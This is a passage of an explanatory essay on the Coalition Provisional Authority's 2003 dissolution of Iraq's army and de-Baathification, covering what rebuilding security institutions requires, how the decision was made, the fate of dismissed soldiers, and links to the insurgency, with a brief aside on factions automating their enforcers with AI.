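# Disbanding the Iraqi Army in 2003 and the Difficulty of Rebuilding Dismantled Security Institutions

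## What a security force consists of, and what can be lost

Building an army takes years, even though a government can abolish one in a day. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq under the American-led occupation, dissolved the armed forces on 23 May 2003 with *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), an order that took effect when it was signed. Five years later, the new Iraqi army had filled only 73 percent of its officer posts and 69 percent of its posts for noncommissioned officers, the sergeants and corporals who train and lead soldiers from day to day. In *An Unhappy Marriage*, a study of relations between soldiers and politicians in Iraq after Saddam Hussein, Gaub (2016) expected the shortage to last until at least 2018.

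A security institution is an army, police force or intelligence service, together with the ministry, schools and records that sustain it. It consists largely of people who know how to do things together. An order can disperse them at once by ending their employment, cancelling their ranks and closing their offices, but a new order cannot recreate their ability to work together. The time needed to rebuild an army depends on which part is being rebuilt, because some abilities return after a few weeks of training while others take most of an officer's career to develop again.

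### The parts of a force

Military planners divide a force into parts in different ways. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) splits fighting power into a physical component (the means), a conceptual one (the thought process) and a moral one (the will), and ranks the moral component first. Morgado (2014), in *Reconstitution as a Guiding Principle to US Army Force Structure*, uses the longer American checklist of doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. Planners use such lists to shape a force whose institutions still exist. When the institutions no longer exist, it is more useful to sort the parts by how they are lost and how long they take to rebuild.

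Individual skills, such as shooting, driving or repairing a radio, are the quickest part of a security force to develop at a basic level. American training for Iraqi troops typically lasted three to five weeks, which Gaub considers little more than basic training. A dismissed soldier takes his skills with him, and they fade without practice.

Officers and NCOs take far longer to train. Gaub says training middle- and higher-ranking officers takes "years or decades". Martin Dempsey, the American general who had led the training of the Iraqi army, told Congress in 2007 that the military academies had been producing second lieutenants for about three years, but that majors, lieutenant colonels and brigadier generals were much harder to produce. A major must first serve as a lieutenant and then as a captain, and extra money or instructors shorten that sequence only a little. Even an army with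 its schools and staffs intact expands slowly. Morgado cites the US Army's chief of staff, Raymond Odierno, as saying that it took thirty-two months to enlarge that army for the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks.

A force also contains teams that have practiced working together. *The Building and Training of Infantry Divisions* (Wiley, 1946) describes the American schedule for new infantry divisions in 1942. The first seventeen weeks covered basic training and the training of small units up to the battalion. Thirteen more weeks trained units from the squad up to the regiment, and the final fourteen trained infantry, artillery and the other branches to operate as one division. So at least twenty-seven of the forty-four weeks were spent teaching people who already had basic skills to work with one another. When a division disperses, it loses this teamwork immediately, even if its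 men keep their individual skills. Heavy turnover does similar damage even when the division stays together. In 1944 the US Army repeatedly took trained men out of divisions still in preparation and sent them overseas as replacements.

Some of what a security force knows is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully put into words. For example, an interrogator may usually be able to tell a frightened witness from a lying one, but be unable to write a manual on how to do it. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, whose definitions appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which can be stored and passed on in documents and computer files. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded that if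 weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been "uninvented", and making them again would partly resemble inventing them.

Even afterwards, it can be hard to establish how much an institution has forgotten. When the American nuclear weapons agency set out to make Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish the W76 warhead, production problems cost it $69 million and the first refurbished weapon was a year late, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO found that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had left. The agency denied losing any knowledge, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but conceded that many of the experienced staff had retired and that this complicated the work.

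Informant networks depend on unwritten knowledge, and they matter most to political police and intelligence services. A file can record an informant's name, but it rarely captures everything his handler knows about him, such as what he wants, what he fears and how much he exaggerates. Once the handler has gone and the state that paid or protected the informant has fallen, neither has much reason to resume the relationship. A new service that captures the old archive gets the names but has to win over each informant again.

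The ministry and its records carry much of an organization's *institutional memory*, which is what it knows through its people, routines, records and relationships. The American founders of Iraq's new Ministry of Defense built it from scratch in six months and staffed it with civilians, for the first time in the country's history. Gaub sees this as a gain for civilian control, but says the ministry had no institutional memory to draw on and no precedent for what it should do. A ministry can therefore be opened and staffed quickly but still take years to function.

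Buildings and weapons are the easiest parts of a security force to replace for anyone with money or a patron who has it, but they achieve little without the rest. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), records that the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to Afghanistan's security forces from 2002 onward and that those forces collapsed in August 2021. An organization can also lose its memory through ordinary staff turnover, without being disbanded by decree. A separate SIGAR report found that the constant rotation of the foreign military and civilian advisers building the Afghan forces "impeded continuity and institutional memory".

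The last component is members' willingness to obey, which can disappear faster than anything else on the list. Four Iraqi divisions were well armed and had at least some training, but they disintegrated in the summer of 2014 as the Islamic State, a jihadist movement, took the city of Mosul. Gaub quotes a commander in one Iraqi division on why some soldiers refused to fight: "No one wants to die for something he doesn't believe in." An army can't set a date for restoring loyalty as it can for restoring marksmanship through training.

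The parts depend on one another. Recruits don't become soldiers without sergeants to train them, and even a capable battalion soon runs out of pay and fuel without a ministry. A rebuilding program therefore tends to move at the speed of its slowest part, unless the builders can get that part from elsewhere. In Iraq they got it from the old army. According to Gaub, 70 percent of the new officer corps and almost every general had served under Saddam Hussein.

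### Terms for breaking up and rebuilding a force

How much of a force survives depends heavily on how it is reduced or dismantled. *Dissolution* means abolishing the force as a legal body and dismissing its members, as the occupation did in Iraq in 2003. *Demobilization* means releasing soldiers from service, whether or not the force survives. The United States demobilized when it cut its ground forces by a quarter between 1991 and 1997, while its academies, staffs and remaining divisions kept operating. A *purge* removes selected members, usually on suspicion of disloyalty or for belonging to the wrong group, from a force that continues to exist. Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014, purged Kurdish officers from the two army divisions in Mosul and replaced them with his own loyalists.

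The United Nations' *4.20 Demobilization* (2023), a manual for officials who help fighters return to civilian life, defines the term more strictly. A member counts as demobilized only after leaving the chain of command and receiving papers that certify civilian status; someone who just goes home has "self-demobilized". The distinction matters for rebuilding because officials who follow the manual register each departing member's name, age and contact details, which gives the state a list of people it could call back. The occupation authorities in Iraq had no such list. Four days before the order, L. Paul Bremer, the head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, wrote that his staff had no employee rosters for the bodies he was about to dissolve, although the defense ministry alone had some 400,000 employees.

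The *recallable pool* consists of former members who are alive, fit, young enough, reachable and willing to serve again. Each condition shrinks the pool, because a former member must meet all five. By 2007, four years after the dissolution, Dempsey was warning that Iraq's pool of qualified officers was "beginning to thin out".

Rebuilding a force requires only part of the pool, a *cadre* of experienced people around whom new recruits form units. Under the American plan of 1942, each new infantry division grew from a cadre of 172 officers and 1,190 enlisted men, selected two to three months ahead. The War Department and an army commander named the officers. The commander of an existing "parent" division chose the enlisted men, and his officers began preparing them for their new posts. Some 450 more officers, many fresh from training schools, and about 13,000 enlisted men then joined the cadre,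 which made up roughly one in eleven of the division. The army soon raised the number of cadre officers to 185 to give new divisions more specially schooled leaders. This method depended on existing divisions, which a country that has dissolved its entire army does not have.

*Reconstitution* means restoring a force until it can carry out its former tasks, as in the effort after 2003 to give Iraq an army able to defend the country again. Morgado uses the word more broadly to include creating entirely new capabilities, and quotes an American planning document of 1992 that describes starting from cadre units and stored equipment, then mobilizing manpower and industry. An appendix to a US Army manual, *Reconstitution*, uses it more narrowly to mean bringing a battered unit back to acceptable strength by shifting resources within it or sending in new ones. The American planners of the early 1990s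 assumed that they would have eight to ten years before they needed the lost capability again. Morgado points out that during such a long wait, the leaders of cadre divisions lose proficiency, industrial know-how is lost without production, and stored equipment goes out of date.

### Loss at a steady rate

A recallable pool shrinks a little every year, and a simple formula covers the case where it does so steadily. If a constant share *d* of whatever is left disappears each year, the share remaining after *t* years is

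(1 − *d*)^*t*

Suppose that death, age, illness, emigration and better jobs remove 8 percent of the remaining pool each year. After one year 92 percent is left, after two years about 85 percent (0.92 × 0.92), and after ten years about 43 percent (0.92^10). Each year's 8 percent comes out of a smaller remainder, so the pool lasts longer than if it lost 8 percent of its original size every year, which would leave 20 percent after ten years. This is exponential loss, usually summarized by the *half-life*, the time it takes to lose half of a stock. If *d* is the fraction lost each year, the half-life is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *d*), or about 8.3 years for an 8 percent annual loss.

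The pool of former members can become useless well before it is empty. The American division of 1942 needed a cadre of 1,362. A country that started with 3,000 suitable people and lost 8 percent of them a year would fall below that number in the tenth year. It would have difficulty sooner if many of those left were former privates and few were former captains.

A steady rate of loss is a simplification. Officers of the same age reach retirement together, so the pool can shrink little for a decade and then drop steeply. Willingness to serve can disappear within a week, as it did around Mosul, and a half-life is unsuitable for describing such sudden losses.

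### Why the question arises for AI

The same quantities would matter to a faction, meaning a group that holds or seeks power over a state and relies on enforcers to keep it, if AI could do the enforcers' work, as some people argue it eventually will. A faction that had replaced its soldiers, police and informers with machines might later want people back, perhaps because the machines had failed or because their supplier had gained too much power over it. The historical evidence can inform this hypothetical only in part, because the armies it covers lost their people to defeat, decree or purge, often under foreign occupation, whereas an automating faction might formally keep its old force while the skills inside it lapsed. The closest parallel may be nuclear disarmament, which also involves giving up a capability that a state might want again. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*,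 Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that breaks down unless people keep working to sustain it. He separates the capacity to reverse disarmament (resources, materials, expertise and infrastructure) from the intent to do so, and he thinks a state determined to rearm regardless of time, difficulty and cost could probably manage it. A faction that needed human enforcers again in the middle of a crisis would have the intent but might have only weeks to recover the capacity.

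## How Iraq's army and ruling party were dissolved in 2003

In May 2003 Bremer signed two orders a week apart. One barred senior Baath Party members from public jobs, and the other abolished the armed forces. The war had already scattered most of the soldiers, so the damage done by the orders is hard to separate from that done by the defeat.

### The forces before the war

The regular army, navy, air force and air defense force made up most of Iraq's military. Saddam Hussein also kept a Republican Guard, a Special Republican Guard, several intelligence agencies and party militias such as the Fedayeen Saddam. In *US Blunders in Iraq*, Pfiffner (2010) counts 385,000 people in the armed forces, 50,000 in presidential security units and 285,000 in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police.

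Nobody could reach a senior post in the military or government without joining the Baath Party, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation of the war. Most army officers were Sunni Muslims, but the conscripts they commanded were mostly Shia, the branch of Islam to which about 60 percent of Iraqis belonged. The army also had far too many generals. In an interview quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Security Sector Reform*, Walter Slocombe, a former Pentagon official who ran security policy for the occupation, said there were 11,000, compared with 300 in the American army. By Pfiffner's total, that is one general for every 35 members of the armed forces. A new army would need the captains and majors but could do without nearly all the generals.

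### Order 1: the party

Bremer issued his first formal act, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), on 16 May, four days after he reached Baghdad. It removed members of the Ba'ath Party's top four ranks (from highest to lowest, the regional command, branches, sections and groups) from public jobs and barred them from taking others. The occupation would also investigate them for crimes and could detain suspects who seemed dangerous or likely to flee.

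A separate clause covered the top three layers of management in every ministry, state company, university and hospital. Investigators had to interview everyone in those layers and remove any full member of the party, even one below the four senior ranks. Pfiffner writes that the order removed these managers whether or not they were senior Baathists, but managers who were not full members could stay. Bremer could exempt people case by case, and those he dismissed could still work in the private sector.

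### Order 2: the armed forces

The order of 23 May dissolved the bodies named in its annex and everything subordinate to them. It gave Bremer control of their property and records and suspended their debts. It cancelled all ranks, released all conscripts, suspended conscription and dismissed every employee with effect from 16 April, five weeks earlier. Dismissed employees would receive a termination payment, which Bremer would set later. People already drawing pensions, including war widows and disabled veterans, would keep them.

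Senior party members would get no payment or pension, and the order presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was a senior member unless he could prove otherwise. The occupation lacked personnel rosters until former Defense Ministry employees came forward with hard drives full of personnel files, as Bensahel and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, recount in *After Saddam* (2008). The files showed that the presumption was wrong, since some generals had never joined the party and some lower-ranking men held senior positions in it. The occupation still depended on the people who had brought the files. In the spring of 2004, its staff discovered that the Iraqis who built the new database had hidden party membership and criminal records behind a password, so searches by anyone else could miss them.

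The order also announced a New Iraqi Corps, which would be professional, non-political and under civilian control, but gave no size or starting date for it. Under a policy outline that Bremer sent to Washington with the draft order, former soldiers below the rank of colonel could apply, though places would be limited, especially for officers. Civilian health agencies could hire military doctors and nurses. The occupation could hire ex-soldiers as guards, but the Coalition Provisional Authority specified that they would be taken on as individuals and "not hired as reconstituted old units".

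The order promised the dismissed soldiers a payment, which the policy outline set at a month's pay, but the occupation had no means of delivering it. *Occupying Iraq* (2009), also from RAND, by Dobbins and colleagues, nonetheless faults the order for making no provision for such payments. Many soldiers had last been paid in February. In July the occupation began paying monthly stipends of $50 for career enlisted men and up to $150 for three-star generals, while conscripts got a single payment of $40. About 280,000 people were receiving regular payments by January 2004, according to RAND's 2008 study.

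The order's annex lists the bodies it abolished. They were the Defense Ministry, all the regular services, both Republican Guards, the intelligence and security agencies, Saddam's bodyguards, the party militias and some bodies with no soldiers, such as the National Assembly and the National Olympic Committee. The list does not include the Interior Ministry. Bremer told Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, that he was sparing the ministry for the time being because it oversaw the police, who were helping to restore order. Pfiffner's three figures for the forces the order dissolved total 720,000, but they include the Interior Ministry. Without it, the total is about 435,000.

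### How the decision was made

Ten weeks earlier, the American government had planned to keep the army. On 12 March, a week before the invasion, President George W. Bush and the National Security Council, his senior advisers on foreign and military policy, agreed to use Iraqi soldiers to help secure the country after the war. The council's staff wanted existing units to stay in their barracks because immediate demobilization would put hundreds of thousands of men out of work. According to RAND's 2008 study, the guidance was that the army would help with reconstruction and three to five of its divisions would become the core of a new force. Only the two Republican Guards and the paramilitary forces would be broken up.

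Baghdad fell on 9 April. Bremer (2007) recalls in *How I Didn't Dismantle Iraq's Army* that eight days later General John Abizaid, deputy commander of American forces in the region, reported that no organized Iraqi units were left. Slocombe and senior Pentagon officials then decided to raise a new army that would employ many of the old officers without restoring the old organization.

Bremer sent Rumsfeld a preliminary draft of the order on 9 May. The next day he sent it to several others for comment, including Douglas Feith, the head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jay Garner, the retired general whom Bremer was about to replace in Baghdad. On 15 May, Garner tried to talk Bremer out of the order but failed.

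The draft that Slocombe submitted to Bremer in *Recommendations concerning Dissolution of Entities and Payment Policies* (2003) listed the Defense Ministry, the Republican Guard and everything subordinate to them. It covered the regular army only by implication, though an attached note on payments mentioned dissolving the "armed forces". The version that Bremer sent to Rumsfeld on 19 May named the army, navy and air force, and Rumsfeld approved it the same day, according to RAND's 2009 history.

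On 22 May Bremer wrote to Bush that he was about to dissolve "Saddam's military and intelligence structures", and he briefed the president and the council by video. Bremer took the lack of objections as approval, though he could not later recall any particular response. Bush wrote back the next day offering his full support. Years later, Bush told a biographer who asked about the decision that the policy had been to keep the army intact and that this "didn't happen".

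Several of the president's usual advisers had no chance to advise him on the order. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and a former general, was out of town and learned of it afterwards. When he asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, what had happened, she said she had been surprised too. Peter Pace, the second-ranking US military officer, said that nobody had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for advice. Feith said that the Joint Chiefs had sent detailed comments, but he admitted that he had not raised the order at the meetings where deputies from different departments reviewed policy.

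It is less clear whether David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces in Iraq, approved the order. Bremer writes that McKiernan received the draft and cleared it. McKiernan told the *New York Times* that he never saw the order or agreed to it. Slocombe wrote in his covering memo at the time that McKiernan had reviewed the draft and discussed much of it but "did not formally comment", which contradicts part of each account. McKiernan may also have seen only a version that did not name the regular army. According to RAND's 2009 history, some officers who went along with the order expected large parts of the army to be recalled soon, which Bremer and Slocombe did not intend. That misunderstanding could explain why honest witnesses remember the episode differently.

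Accounts still differ on who made the decision. Bremer insists that senior civilian and military officials considered the policy carefully and that he did not act on his own. The Iraq Inquiry quotes RAND's 2008 study, which places the decision in Washington in early May, before Bremer left for Baghdad. Pfiffner thinks it most likely came from Vice President Dick Cheney. He cites a remark, attributed to Bremer, that the decision had been made above Rumsfeld's pay grade. He also thinks the fact that nobody in the White House defended the decision points to Cheney, whose staff were known for not leaking. That silence is weak evidence, however, and the documents point to the Pentagon. Slocombe drafted the order, Bremer pressed for it, Rumsfeld approved it and Bush let it go ahead.

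The British played a small part. Slocombe described the plan to officials in London on 13 May, and according to Bremer, they accepted that the army had already demobilized. But the Iraq Inquiry reports that a week after the order, the Foreign Office warned its embassy in Washington that laying off the regular army without pay could harm security.

### Whether the army had already dissolved itself

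Slocombe said in 2004, "We didn't disband the army. The army disbanded itself." Bremer told ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, that the enlisted men took their rifles and went home, many of them wrecking their barracks first out of hatred for their officers, and that looters destroyed what remained. Jonathon Riley, a British general who helped to train the new army, also told the Iraq Inquiry that the old one had disbanded itself before Bremer's order.

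Critics of the order accept that the soldiers had gone home but dispute what this meant. From June 2002, American aircraft had dropped leaflets urging Iraqi troops not to fight and promising those who complied a place in the army after Saddam. Many soldiers could therefore have gone home believing that they were following American instructions and would be called back. According to Pfiffner, an American colonel, John Agoglia, made this point to Slocombe.

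American officers were also preparing to recall the Iraqi army. Ricardo Sanchez, who took command of the occupation's ground forces that summer, later wrote that Abizaid had approached former Iraqi generals, received a positive response and planned to bring units back. Bremer, however, remembers Abizaid preferring a new army. In Baghdad, Colonel Paul Hughes was negotiating with Iraqi officers, and by mid-May 137,000 people had registered to return, about 36 percent of Pfiffner's figure for the armed forces. Bremer's office ordered the talks to stop on 14 May.

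The 137,000 registrations are the best evidence that the army could have been recalled. But Hughes told Pfiffner that the enlisted men came mainly for a $20 payment, and RAND's 2008 study describes soldiers registering for emergency payments, not for service. The registrations show that a large part of the army was alive and within reach, which meets two of the conditions for a recallable pool. They do not show how many men were fit to serve or would have obeyed their old officers. American intelligence estimated that most of the army could have returned within two weeks, but nobody tested the estimate.

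Bremer considered the political objections to recalling the army more important than the practical ones. Saddam's army had killed Kurds in huge numbers in the 1980s and had helped crush a Shia uprising in 1991. According to Bremer, the Kurdish leaders Masoud Barzani and Jalal Talabani told him the Kurds would secede if he recalled the army, and Shia leaders feared "Saddamism without Saddam". He also argued that American troops would have had to go into villages and force Shia conscripts back under officers they hated.

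The argument about conscripts is only an argument against recalling the whole army. The occupation could have released the conscripts, as it did, and still kept career officers and sergeants whom it had vetted. The objections of the Kurdish and Shia leaders are harder to answer, since their communities together made up about 80 percent of the population. But RAND's 2009 history notes that the army was a national symbol that parts of the Shia community respected. The March plan would also have broken up the forces closest to Saddam.

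Bremer thought events in Fallujah settled the matter. In the spring of 2004, American Marines reassembled a brigade of the old army there under a former general. Iraqi politicians resigned or threatened to, and the brigade went over to the insurgents. But this happened a year after the dissolution, in a city already fighting the Americans, so it is weak evidence of what career soldiers would have done in May 2003 if they had kept their pay and rank.

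The evidence supports Bremer and Slocombe on the army's physical condition. By mid-April its units had dispersed, its barracks were in ruins and its conscripts had gone home. No order could have quickly reversed this. Garner's staff had a demobilization plan, but it depended on the soldiers still being in their barracks and was useless once they had left.

Much of what takes longest to replace in an army still existed. Officers and sergeants with years of service were still in the country, and many knew whom they had served with and whom they trusted. Their personnel files had survived on hard drives, and their ranks still established seniority. A recall could have used all of this, even if the men had to meet in tents. The order cancelled their ranks and abolished their employer, and the accompanying policy ruled out bringing back old units. Three quarters of the new army's first recruits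 had served in the old one, but they returned as individuals. The occupation authorities mixed them with newcomers and offered some former colonels the rank of major.

Dobbins and his colleagues conclude that the occupation should have put the whole army on inactive status, kept paying it and recalled people selectively. They see this as close to what eventually happened, but without the shock of abolishing the army. It would have cost little more than the stipends the occupation paid anyway, and allowed whole units to return as well as individuals.

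The experience of the police suggests that recalling the old army might have had limited benefits. Many policemen had also deserted, and the occupation called them back to their old force. RAND's 2009 history finds that the police took even longer to become effective than the army the occupation built from scratch. It blames the failure to reform and rebuild either force promptly more than the decision to keep one and abolish the other.

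### How many people de-Baathification removed

Everyone who tried to predict how many people Order 1 would affect came up with a number well below the later estimates.

| Date | Estimate | Who was counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 25,000 | Full party members, in a plan by the National Security Council staff | RAND |
| May 2003 | up to 5,000 | Top three party ranks only, the limit that British officials preferred | Iraq Inquiry |
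| May 2003 | about 20,000 | Top four ranks, by Bremer's account | Iraq Inquiry |
| May 2003 | 30,000 to 33,000 | Top four ranks, by British estimates | Iraq Inquiry |
| Later estimate | 85,000 to 100,000 | Everyone removed | Pfiffner |

One reason for the gap is that nobody knew how big the party was. Bremer's figure of 20,000 was 1 percent of an estimated two million members. British military intelligence had put the membership at 600,000 to 700,000, and John Sawers, the British envoy in Baghdad, thought the top four ranks made up 5 to 10 percent of the party.

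Most of the error seems to have come from the fourth rank, the group members. Sawers had warned that including them might go one level too far. Al-Lami, an official of Iraq's de-Baathification commission, said that the purge had affected at most 100,000 people, 80 percent of them group members, in a statement reproduced in Informed Comment's *De-Baathification Statistics* (2005). That could mean as many as 80,000 group members, while the British estimates imply about 25,000. Some of them were not really party leaders. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the committees that later heard appeals had to consider whether a person held the fourth rank solely because he had been a prisoner in the war with Iran.

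The totals may also differ in whom they include. RAND's 2009 history, as cited by the Iraq Inquiry, found that only about 10,000 people left office in the first three months. The higher figures probably include people whom Iraqi politicians removed after they took over the process.

More than 80 percent of those affected worked in education, al-Lami said. But the loss of managers and technicians mattered more to the state's ability to function. The Washington Times (2003) reported that month that the CIA and the State Department had wanted a much smaller purge to preserve some continuity in government. The CIA's station chief in Baghdad warned Bremer that he was about to dismiss the technicians who ran the electricity, water and transport systems. At the Health Ministry, the order forced out a third of the staff and eight of the twelve most senior officials, according to Pfiffner. The purge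 also extended to the police, whom Order 2 had deliberately spared. On 30 May the British Foreign Office reported that it was affecting policemen who had proved effective and willing to work with the occupation.

Bremer calls it a myth that the purge crippled the government. He told ADST that ministers and their deputies had fled before Baghdad fell, that most civil servants stayed at their desks, and that the real trouble was a fear of making decisions, learned under Saddam. Andy Bearpark, the occupation's director of operations, also thought critics exaggerated the damage, but told the Iraq Inquiry he had no evidence for this. Bremer's point about the ministers is fair, but it does not cover the officials immediately below them. He exempted nearly all the directors who handled administration, because without them the ministries could not pay their staff. *Lessons of De-Baathification in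 Iraq* (2013), which summarizes a field study by the ICTJ, an organization that works on justice after conflict, attributes the collapse of many state functions to the purge.

Exemptions and appeals were supposed to limit the damage. Under rules of 3 June 2003, American military investigators identified party members and review committees heard their cases. The committees considered whether a person had joined to keep a job or support a family, would renounce the party, still had the respect of colleagues or was indispensable to the occupation. By August, Ryan Crocker, a senior American diplomat in Baghdad, was warning Bremer that exceptions took too long to grant and that practice differed around the country. He proposed giving the work to Iraqis, who he thought would judge individual cases better.

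The result was a harsher purge. In September the Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians appointed by the occupation, put a commission under Ahmed Chalabi in charge. Chalabi was a former exile who had pressed for a thorough purge. The commission first decided to cancel the exemptions already given to people of the fourth rank and to extend the ban to other parts of public life, including the media. Bremer signed both decisions into law on 4 November. He later said he should have given the job to a panel of non-political Iraqi lawyers.

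In April 2004 Bremer said the policy was sound but had been "poorly implemented", and announced that thousands of teachers could return to work. Many had trouble doing so. By late May other people had taken some of the university posts, and reinstated schoolteachers were competing for jobs with about 6,000 colleagues whom Saddam had dismissed for political reasons, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

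## Where the dismissed soldiers and officers went

Soldiers and officers of an abolished army keep their training, their contacts and often their weapons. For some years afterwards, a rival who recruits them can use that training, so dissolution can transfer military capacity as well as destroy it. Which men join the rival matters more than how many, because a conscript has few skills that an armed group lacks, while a staff officer who can plan an attack and knows which former colleagues to trust with it is much harder to find.

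### Conscripts, career soldiers and stipends

Conscripts were the largest group. RFE/RL (2003) put their number at about 300,000, including reservists. Most had gone home before the order, and few had reason to want the army back. The occupation authorities had no regular contact with them after paying them severance once.

The occupation expected to pay stipends to 200,000 to 250,000 career soldiers who had lost their profession, according to Stars and Stripes' *Recruiting effort begins for Iraqi army*. Thousands demonstrated for pay in several cities in the spring of 2003. On 18 June, hundreds gathered outside the occupation's headquarters in Baghdad to demand back wages or other work, as Al Bawaba's *Saddam's disgruntled ex-soldiers go on US payroll starting mid-July* (2003) recounts, and American troops shot two of them. The Christian Science Monitor reported that both died and that unemployed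 officers were threatening to arm themselves and attack American forces.

Five days later, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Good News for Iraqi Soldiers* (2003) announced monthly stipends. Payments began on 15 July, 53 days after the dissolution. Recipients had to renounce Baathism and violence. Bremer later told ADST that officers received twice what Saddam had paid them, but his own press release had promised slightly less than their old pay.

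The first payments went badly. American public radio reported that around 6,000 officers lined up for hours in Baghdad to collect $100 each (Westervelt, 2003, *Iraqi Army Officers Queue Up for Pay Day*). A few weeks later, the line at the Baghdad payment station was nearly a mile long, in temperatures above 115 degrees Fahrenheit, and some of the military policemen keeping order carried ax handles. By then the station had paid $6.8 million to 113,000 people, or about $60 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Line Stretches Nearly a Mile for Military Stipends in Baghdad*. Colonel Salah Lami waited almost nine hours and left with nothing. He found it humiliating to stand in line with common soldiers, and he warned that when Iraqis lost patience it would be "very hard on the Americans".

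The system improved once the occupation moved payments to 159 bank branches and made them quarterly. By January 2004, 280,000 people were drawing stipends, more than the highest forecast. That figure overstates the number of career soldiers. RAND found that the program also covered Defense Ministry civilians, military cadets and the families of men missing since the war with Iran, and that many people tried to collect twice.

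The program excluded senior party members, the Special Republican Guard, the Fedayeen Saddam and anyone who had worked for the internal security services. These groups included the men with the most practice in surveillance and clandestine violence.

### New jobs, exile and armed groups

Few of the dismissed could expect to return to soldiering soon. The occupation authorities planned an army of 40,000 within two years, or one place for every five or six career soldiers they expected to pay. Arab News' *Iraqi Ex-Soldiers to Be Paid Salaries* quotes Slocombe acknowledging that most of the old army "will not be able to continue military careers".

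A new guard force, the Facilities Protection Service, initially offered more jobs than the new army. It recruited mainly former soldiers and guards to protect ministries, schools, hospitals and warehouses. It grew from about 4,000 people in early August 2003 to 17,000 by the end of that month and 40,000 by the following April. Most received three days of training, and the standard pay was $50 a month. By the end of 2003, roughly 2,500 were not turning up for work. The jobs kept former sergeants in contact with the state but gave them no practice in leading soldiers.

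| Group | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscripts and reservists due a single payment | about 300,000 | June 2003 | RFE/RL |
| Career soldiers expected to qualify for stipends | 200,000 to 250,000 | June 2003 | Stars and Stripes |
| People receiving regular stipends | about 280,000 | January 2004 | RAND |
| Facilities guards, mainly former soldiers and guards | about 40,000 | April 2004 | RAND |
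| Old-army soldiers in the new army's first battalion | about 525 of 700 | October 2003 | RAND |

These groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added to get a total. The first two together exceed Pfiffner's count of the whole armed forces by at least 115,000, probably because they include reservists.

The occupation authorities could count the people they paid, but they had no comparable way to count those who left the country or joined armed groups. In PBS's *How Saddam's Former Soldiers Are Fueling the Rise of ISIS* (2014), the terrorism researcher Brian Fishman said that many Baathists had in effect been forced out to Syria, but he gave no number. Some who stayed in Iraq joined Baathist-leaning insurgent groups. The main one was the Jaish Rijaal al-Tariqa al-Naqshabandiyya, which the Middle East Forum's *Islamic State* distinguishes from the jihadists. Fishman said that from late 2006,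 some Baathists stayed in the insurgency while others joined the Americans against Sunni militants.

### Whether the dissolution caused the insurgency

Dissolving the army probably made the insurgency larger and more skilled, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. The evidence is poor for the stronger claim that Iraq would have had no insurgency without the order.

The timing gives the claim some support. Officers were threatening violence within a month of the order, and Bremer remembers the insurgency picking up by late October 2003. By then, however, the occupation had been paying stipends for three months. Protests had stopped when it announced the program, but attacks continued to grow, so missing wages cannot be the main explanation. Bremer concludes that officers who joined the insurgency did so because they opposed the new political order. His decision could still be to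 blame, because it took away their rank and standing as well as their salaries. When the International Crisis Group, a research organization, interviewed former soldiers in 2003, it found that their anger came from nationalism, hurt pride and nostalgia for old privileges. One soldier complained that he and his comrades had risked execution by going home when Bush told them to.

The Marine general in charge of American detention in Iraq told reporters that most detainees were unemployed and that the largest group had attacked for pay, according to DVIDS, an American military news service. These findings do not show how many detainees had served in the old army.

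About 80 percent of the detainees were Sunnis from central and northern Iraq, the Pulitzer Center reported when the largest camp, Camp Bucca, held some 18,000 people. Most of the dismissed conscripts were Shia, so joblessness among ex-soldiers in general would probably have led to a larger share of Shia detainees. The figure is consistent with anger among the mostly Sunni officers, but also with Sunni fear of a Shia-led state or with American troops making most of their arrests in Sunni areas.

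Some of the violence was organized by people whose involvement had nothing to do with the order. In August 2003 a bomb in Najaf killed more than 100 people, including a leading Shia cleric. In *The Biography of Abu Ali al-Anbari*, al-Tamimi judges that the bombing was most likely carried out by the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian jihadist whose group later became the Islamic State. Zarqawi had been in Baghdad before the invasion.

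Saddam's preparations are another possible cause. According to an American intelligence report described in *Seeds of Chaos* (Pound, 2004), he sent more than 1,000 security and intelligence officers for two months of guerrilla training in the fall of 2002. *Pentagon* (Democracy Now!, 2004) relays a *New York Times* story that the Pentagon's intelligence agency believed Saddam's secret service had planned the insurgency before Baghdad fell, although the newspaper had not seen the agency's report. In April 2004, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told Congress that former members of M-14, the special operations branch of Iraqi intelligence, were taking part in attacks (Belida, 2004, *Pentagon/Iraq*).

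The Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions* reports that later research in Iraqi records and interviews with former officials found "no national plans to embark on a guerrilla war" after a defeat. Saddam had spread munitions around the country to protect them and to use them in a long conventional war or against a revolt. This is better evidence than wartime leaks, though the researchers had not yet reviewed every record. The accounts are compatible, because Saddam could have trained a thousand men in guerrilla tactics without planning for his own overthrow.

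Those men and munitions would have been available to insurgents regardless of Bremer's orders. Keeping the regular army on the payroll might have stopped thousands of ordinary captains and majors from helping M-14 bomb makers, though it would not have given the bomb makers themselves other work.

### Former officers in the Islamic State

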